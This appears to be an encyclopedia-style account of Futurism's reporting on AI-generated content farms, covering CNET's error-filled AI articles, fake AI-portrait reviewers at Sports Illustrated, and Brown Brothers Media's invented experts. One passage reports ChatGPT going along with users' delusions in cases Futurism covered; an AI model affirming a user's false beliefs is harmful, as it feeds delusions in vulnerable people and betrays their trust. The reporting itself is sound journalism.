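Christian's explanation begins with the confident tone of language models, which CNET's tool kept even when it explained car loans wrongly. Editors therefore didn't get the warning that a weak human writer often gives, such as a clumsy sentence or an obvious gap. Christian thought this was worst for beginners, who were the most likely to read an article on compound interest and the least likely to catch its mistakes. Anawalt noticed something similar in the Men's Journal article, which was close enough to the science "to have the ring of truth".

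Christian suggested that professional editors missed the errors because their attention had drifted, and compared them with safety drivers in self-driving cars, who tend to lose focus when the car does nearly all the work. Farid also wondered whether the authoritative tone had made editors less careful, and Gizmodo argued that checking large volumes of AI text demands an unrealistic degree of attention. Lapses in attention are a plausible explanation, but nobody had interviewed the editors or timed their work. They may instead have had too much to do, as Men's Journal's staff page listed five people, two of them part-time.

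The evidence is better for Christian's third claim, that search income rewards volume. His article *Leaked Messages Show How CNET's Parent Company Really Sees AI-Generated Content* quoted Kevin Hughes, who ran AI content for Red Ventures' education sites, boasting on LinkedIn that AI could write 750 words for less than a penny. The Verge had found estimates of around $250 for each credit card signup. At those prices, one signup would pay for the unedited text of 25,000 articles. A publisher can then make money from articles that hardly anybody finds useful, and an hour of editing costs far more than generating the article did.

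In the messages, Jake Gronsky, Red Ventures' director of search engine optimization, feared that Google would punish the company's sites and concluded that labelling the articles had been a mistake. He compared disclosure to "telling the IRS you have a cash-only business". His opinion wasn't necessarily company policy, but another manager wrote, after conversations with senior leaders, that the company would deliberately use the word "AI" less and talk about "tooling" instead.

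Christian hoped that public anger, advertisers or Google might make the practice less attractive. Google said it ranked pages by how useful they were, regardless of how publishers had made them, though Danny Sullivan added that it would treat anything written to game the rankings as spam. Christian asked Google whether Red Ventures had broken that rule, but Google didn't comment.

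## Editing Futurism's AI coverage and investigating Brown Brothers Media

In November 2023, Futurism reported again on Arena Group, the publisher of Men's Journal, this time in a story by Maggie Harrison Dupré about Sports Illustrated.

### Sports Illustrated and ChatGPT

Harrison Dupré found that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of people who didn't exist. One of them, Drew Ortiz, had no other presence online, and his portrait came from a website that offered AI-generated headshots, according to The Hustle's *Another publication accused of serving up AI-generated crap*. Anonymous sources told Futurism that Ortiz was one of several fake authors. Arena replied that a contractor, AdVon Commerce, had supplied the reviews and assured it that humans wrote them, some under pen names. Arena ended the partnership.

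A fake portrait is good evidence of a fake writer, but a real freelancer could still have written the review under that name. Futurism got better evidence of how the reviews were produced when an insider supplied a training video for a later investigation of AdVon. According to a passage copied on downes.ca, the video showed an AdVon manager opening a list of the best yoga mats in the company's publishing software. The byline was Damon Ward, another of Sports Illustrated's invented writers, and the article's source field contained the word "AI". One video can't establish how AdVon produced all its reviews, but it is hard to reconcile with what AdVon had told Arena.

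The AdVon investigation found invented writers in publications including Us Weekly and the Los Angeles Times. It also put Futurism in an awkward position, because AdVon had ties to Futurism's owner, Recurrent. When Futurism sent questions, AdVon's cofounder "pointedly" brought up his business and personal connections with Recurrent's chief executive and executive chairman, according to an extract quoted on grishka.me. Futurism disclosed the ties, reported "zero interference" from Recurrent and published the story. This is evidence of Futurism's editorial independence, though it is only one case.

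The Verge also investigated AdVon and traced the company's origins to at least 2018, when its founder was already mixing product reviews with marketing. Techdirt's *The Real Money In Modern ‘Journalism’ Now Involves Filling The Internet* drew on that finding. The Verge added that if any clients had paid for placement in the reviews, not telling readers clearly would have broken US law on deceptive practices. Such payments would have been a new form of the paid brand mentions Christian investigated as a freelancer, without the need to find a contributor willing to take the money.

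Arena has since renamed itself Paradium.AI. In *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that the company had heavy third-quarter losses during its "all in" turn to AI. The losses came three years after the fake-reviewer scandal, so they are weak evidence of the scandal's effect on the company.

Harrison Dupré also wrote Futurism's June 2025 stories about people who became obsessed with ChatGPT and developed severe delusions. Relatives described people who had come to believe they had a special mission or that the chatbot was some kind of higher power. A follow-up covered users who ended up in psychiatric hospitals or jail. Accounts like these can show that heavy chatbot use and delusions occurred together and that a chatbot went along with a user's beliefs, but not how many of the people would have become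 ill anyway.

Harrison Dupré has the sole byline on both the Sports Illustrated story and the delusion stories, so the credit for the reporting is Harrison Dupré's alone. Christian was a senior editor at the site throughout, and his job included assigning and editing stories. He was therefore probably involved, but how much is unknown.

### What Brown Brothers Media did with the sites it bought

Christian shared the byline on Futurism's next big investigation of a publisher, published on 17 September 2026. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) described Brown Brothers Media, a company that three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, run. ("Slop" is a pejorative word for low-quality AI-generated content.) The company began in the early 2020s with a few brands, including several the brothers had started, such as Justin's Ideapod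 and Lachlan's Hack Spirit. It later bought publications that other people had built.

The purchases included Space Daily, which dates from 1995, and VegOut, a magazine about plant-based food. Silicon Canals, founded in Amsterdam in 2014 to cover European startups, joined the network in November 2025. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported that the company bought sites known for a particular kind of journalism and then filled them with AI-generated articles. By their count, the network published many thousands of articles a month to attract readers through Google and other platforms.

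Former insiders told the reporters that in 2024 the company had fired a "stunning proportion" of its writers as it adopted AI. A few months later, Justin Brown uploaded a video of himself hiking through an Australian national park and warning that AI would take writers' jobs, without mentioning his own company. According to A.V. Club's *Read This* summary of the investigation, many of the company's gig writers had been in Southeast Asia, including Vietnam, where the brothers had moved because living and labor were cheap.

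VegOut's founder, Maggie Ortlieb, ran the magazine for about ten years before selling it. She complained that the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

The company kept the old names and founding dates but changed the subjects. Space Daily's slogan is now "Space, science, and the human mind", and its author page *Lachlan Brown* lists Brown as editor in chief with a special interest in "the psychology of ambition, isolation, and meaning under extremes". Space War's *Masthead* (2026) lists the same interest for him, though that site otherwise covers drones and rockets. Silicon Canals published an article on 2 September 2026 whose headline began *Psychology says people who avoid eye contact in conversation aren't necessarily aloof* (2026) and went on for 40 words. Popular psychology suits this business well because nearly everybody is a possible reader and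 writers don't have to report from events.

Some Space Daily headlines have become milder since publication. One article's web address still contains the claim that psychology "says" the way self-taught people solve problems is "fundamentally different", but its headline now reads that they "may solve problems differently". Web addresses usually preserve the original headline, so somebody probably weakened the claim later. This fits the company's account of a review of its older articles and suggests that the original claim was stronger than the research behind it.

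### Advertising and the 50 million page views

CNET's owner relied heavily on credit card commissions, but Brown Brothers Media makes most of its money from display advertising, according to its *Editorial Guidelines* (2026). Display ads pay a small amount each time a page loads, so the business depends on cheaply attracting very large numbers of readers.

The company claimed in a May 2025 press release that its sites had passed 50 million page views a month. Harrison Dupré and Christian put the figure in their headline, attributed it to the company, and warned that a site's traffic is hard for outsiders to verify. The figure was 16 months old when their story came out. It predated the purchase of Silicon Canals, and almost certainly that of Space Daily, which Futurism estimated was getting ten million page views a month, so the network may have been much larger by then.

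If advertisers paid $5 per thousand page views, 50 million views a month would bring in $250,000. The real rate could easily be half or double that, but a business this size can comfortably support three owners if its articles cost almost nothing to make.

Justin Brown claimed more in *2025 Year in Review*, writing that the network had reached more than 200 million readers in 2025, over 100 million of them through VegOut. He didn't explain how he counted readers. It is hard to believe that 100 million different people read a vegan food magazine in one year. If the company added up monthly visitors, someone who came back every month would count 12 times.

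Most of the readers seemed to come from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian found the company's sites at the top of the "For You" tab in Google News, often with several slightly different versions of the same story. The Silicon Canals page on eye contact also contains an account tag for AdSense, Google's advertising service for publishers. Google keeps part of what advertisers pay through AdSense, so it probably earned money from articles that Google News was recommending.

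### The invented NASA engineer

The clearest example of the company's false bylines comes from Christian's colleague Tangermann, whose *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (2026) examined two Space Daily authors. "Dr. Katherine Chen" was supposedly a former systems engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who had spent 15 years designing autonomous systems for deep space missions. "Dr. James Whitfield" was supposedly an aerospace medicine researcher at the European Space Agency.

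The agency told Futurism that Whitfield didn't work there and that it had no record that he ever had. NASA declined to comment on Chen, though Tangermann found no mention of her on its website. The evidence about Whitfield is much stronger because his supposed employer checked its records, while many real engineers never appear on their employer's website. But after Futurism began investigating, Chen's profile disappeared, along with Whitfield's and a vast number of articles, and the company then admitted the general practice.

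In a statement to Futurism, the company conceded that before May 2026 its publications had used bylines that didn't identify real people, and that some of the biographies included false credentials. "That was wrong," it added. It said it had stopped using those bylines in May and had begun to remove or correct the older articles.

An invented engineer does more harm than an anonymous article would, because readers who can't judge a claim about spacecraft will reasonably rely on someone with 15 years at a NASA laboratory. The CNET articles at least appeared under a vague staff byline, which gave readers no false expert to trust.

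### How the reporters linked the sites

*Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) appeared the day after the main investigation and listed the sites that Futurism had connected to the company. Some of the evidence came from archived web pages, one of which named Rudá Iandé as the company's creative director. Iandé, a Brazilian shaman, had founded a site called The Vessel with Justin Brown, and his personal website was labelled a "Brown Brothers Media company". Harrison Dupré covered about a dozen early brands, including one devoted to the teachings of the brothers' mother, and then the publications the company had bought.

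Other connections were easy to check. Brown Brothers Media welcomed Silicon Canals, VegOut and Space Daily to the network in its *Company News*, and Space War names the company as its operator. Justin Brown wrote that each publication carried code identifying Brown Brothers Media as its parent, so that search engines could recognize the relationship. The company was fairly open about ownership but much less open about who wrote the articles.

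Archived pages mattered more once the deletions began. After Space Daily removed Chen's biography, Tangermann could still link to an April 2026 copy. Without such copies, a company can respond to questions about a page by deleting it, as HuffPost contributors seem to have done when Christian looked into their posts in 2018.

The amount of text that came from AI is harder to establish. A.V. Club reported that Futurism judged much of the sites' output to be entirely AI-generated, while the company admitted to varying degrees of AI assistance. Outsiders can't settle the question from style alone, since people also write formulaic articles. The former insiders' accounts and the number of articles are better evidence. A.V. Club also mentioned invented authors whose life stories contained impossible contradictions, which real people would be unlikely to produce when writing about themselves.

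### The company's changing rules on bylines

The company's admission contradicts an earlier statement to its readers. In *Investing in Editorial Quality Across Our Network*, Justin Brown wrote that "our writers are real people with real expertise in their subject areas". The post is undated, but it sits just below the review of 2025 in the company's news, so it probably went up around the end of that year. By its own account, the company was still publishing under invented names then.

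The May 2026 guidelines allowed pen names but required a real staff member or freelancer behind each one. In an undated description of its editorial framework, Brown Brothers Media also allowed a pen name to be "an editorial device" for personal essays "where a consistent voice serves the piece", provided that the byline page disclosed this. The company said in the same passage that it didn't present "fabricated personas". But a personal essay's force depends on its events having happened to somebody, and a reader who never clicks on the byline wouldn't know that the narrator was a device.

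Silicon Canals (2026) published another version of its disclosure on 19 October, a month after the investigation. It told readers that AI "may produce much of an initial draft" and that a team member reviews and approves every article. A named byline now identifies the person who approved publication. The disclosure is honest in its way, but it changes what a byline means, because most readers will assume that the person named wrote the article.

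Silicon Canals also promised to publish pieces about behavior only if they related to work, money or companies, a standard the article on eye contact probably wouldn't meet.

### A short halt in publishing

On 30 September, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing "for now". Google had given them only a generic comment during their reporting and hadn't seemed to take any lasting action, but that appeared to change after the story came out. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek account, reported that the sites had vanished from Google News within about two weeks. Even a search for a site's exact name brought up only its social media accounts, mentions elsewhere or unrelated organizations.

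Madata.GR was relaying other coverage, so it isn't an independent source. Still, given the order of events, the investigation probably prompted Google to act. The halt also makes business sense if Google removed the sites, since an advertising business that has lost most of its readers gains little from publishing thousands more articles.

The halt ended on at least one other company site, The Blog Herald. *Justin Brown*, an author page there, lists an article dated 18 October 2026 about readers who canceled their Washington Post subscriptions after the paper stopped endorsing presidential candidates. The Blog Herald now promises to cover how the media "is dividing us on purpose". This is only one article, compared with thousands a month before the halt, so the company may have resumed publishing on a much smaller scale.

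### Reception and tone

A.V. Club recommended the investigation on the day it appeared and called its case "compelling". It repeated a comparison in which the company's sites got more monthly page views than NPR and nearly as many as the Washington Post. Page views are a useful indication of the sites' scale, but they don't measure how long visitors stayed.

Wired's Kate Knibbs had earlier reported on a similar business, which used AI to revive trusted names. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* describes how she found AI-generated articles on the Hairpin, a much-loved blog that had closed, and then found one entrepreneur in Serbia with more than 2,000 such sites. Her series was a finalist for a technology reporting award. Harrison Dupré and Christian showed that a company could use AI this way at publications that were still operating, and get the results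 to the top of Google News.

Their follow-up is open to more criticism. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *You Know Those Three Brothers Who Buy Struggling News Sites* that Ideapod had "deep ties" to Ghislaine Maxwell, the convicted sex trafficker and associate of Jeffrey Epstein. A media owner's background is a legitimate subject, but ties to Maxwell aren't evidence of any part in her crimes and have no bearing on whether the company's articles were accurate. Readers who came for the reporting on AI could easily mistake the ties for evidence about the articles' accuracy.

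That story's full headline is 29 words long, and the main investigation's is 30, though Harrison Dupré and Christian had criticized Brown Brothers Media for "extremely long and emotionally manipulative headlines". Futurism's headlines did at least introduce months of reporting, and the main one attributed the traffic figure to the company. But the stories also include a button asking readers to make Futurism a preferred source on Google. Arena, which had called the site's coverage sensational in 2023, had a point about the presentation, even where the findings held up.

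### Changing newsroom rules

Newsrooms have become more accepting of AI since Christian tested CNET's articles. In 2023, critics attacked CNET for making readers click to see its AI disclosure. By 2026, Harrison Dupré reported, the Wall Street Journal was allowing opinion writers to use AI without any disclosure. Silicon Canals now says that AI drafts its articles and humans approve them, a process similar to the one CNET defended.

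Using AI is therefore no longer enough to distinguish a content farm from a respectable newspaper. A Journal columnist who drafts with AI is still a real person whose reputation can suffer if the column is wrong, whereas Space Daily could delete Katherine Chen when a reporter asked who she was.
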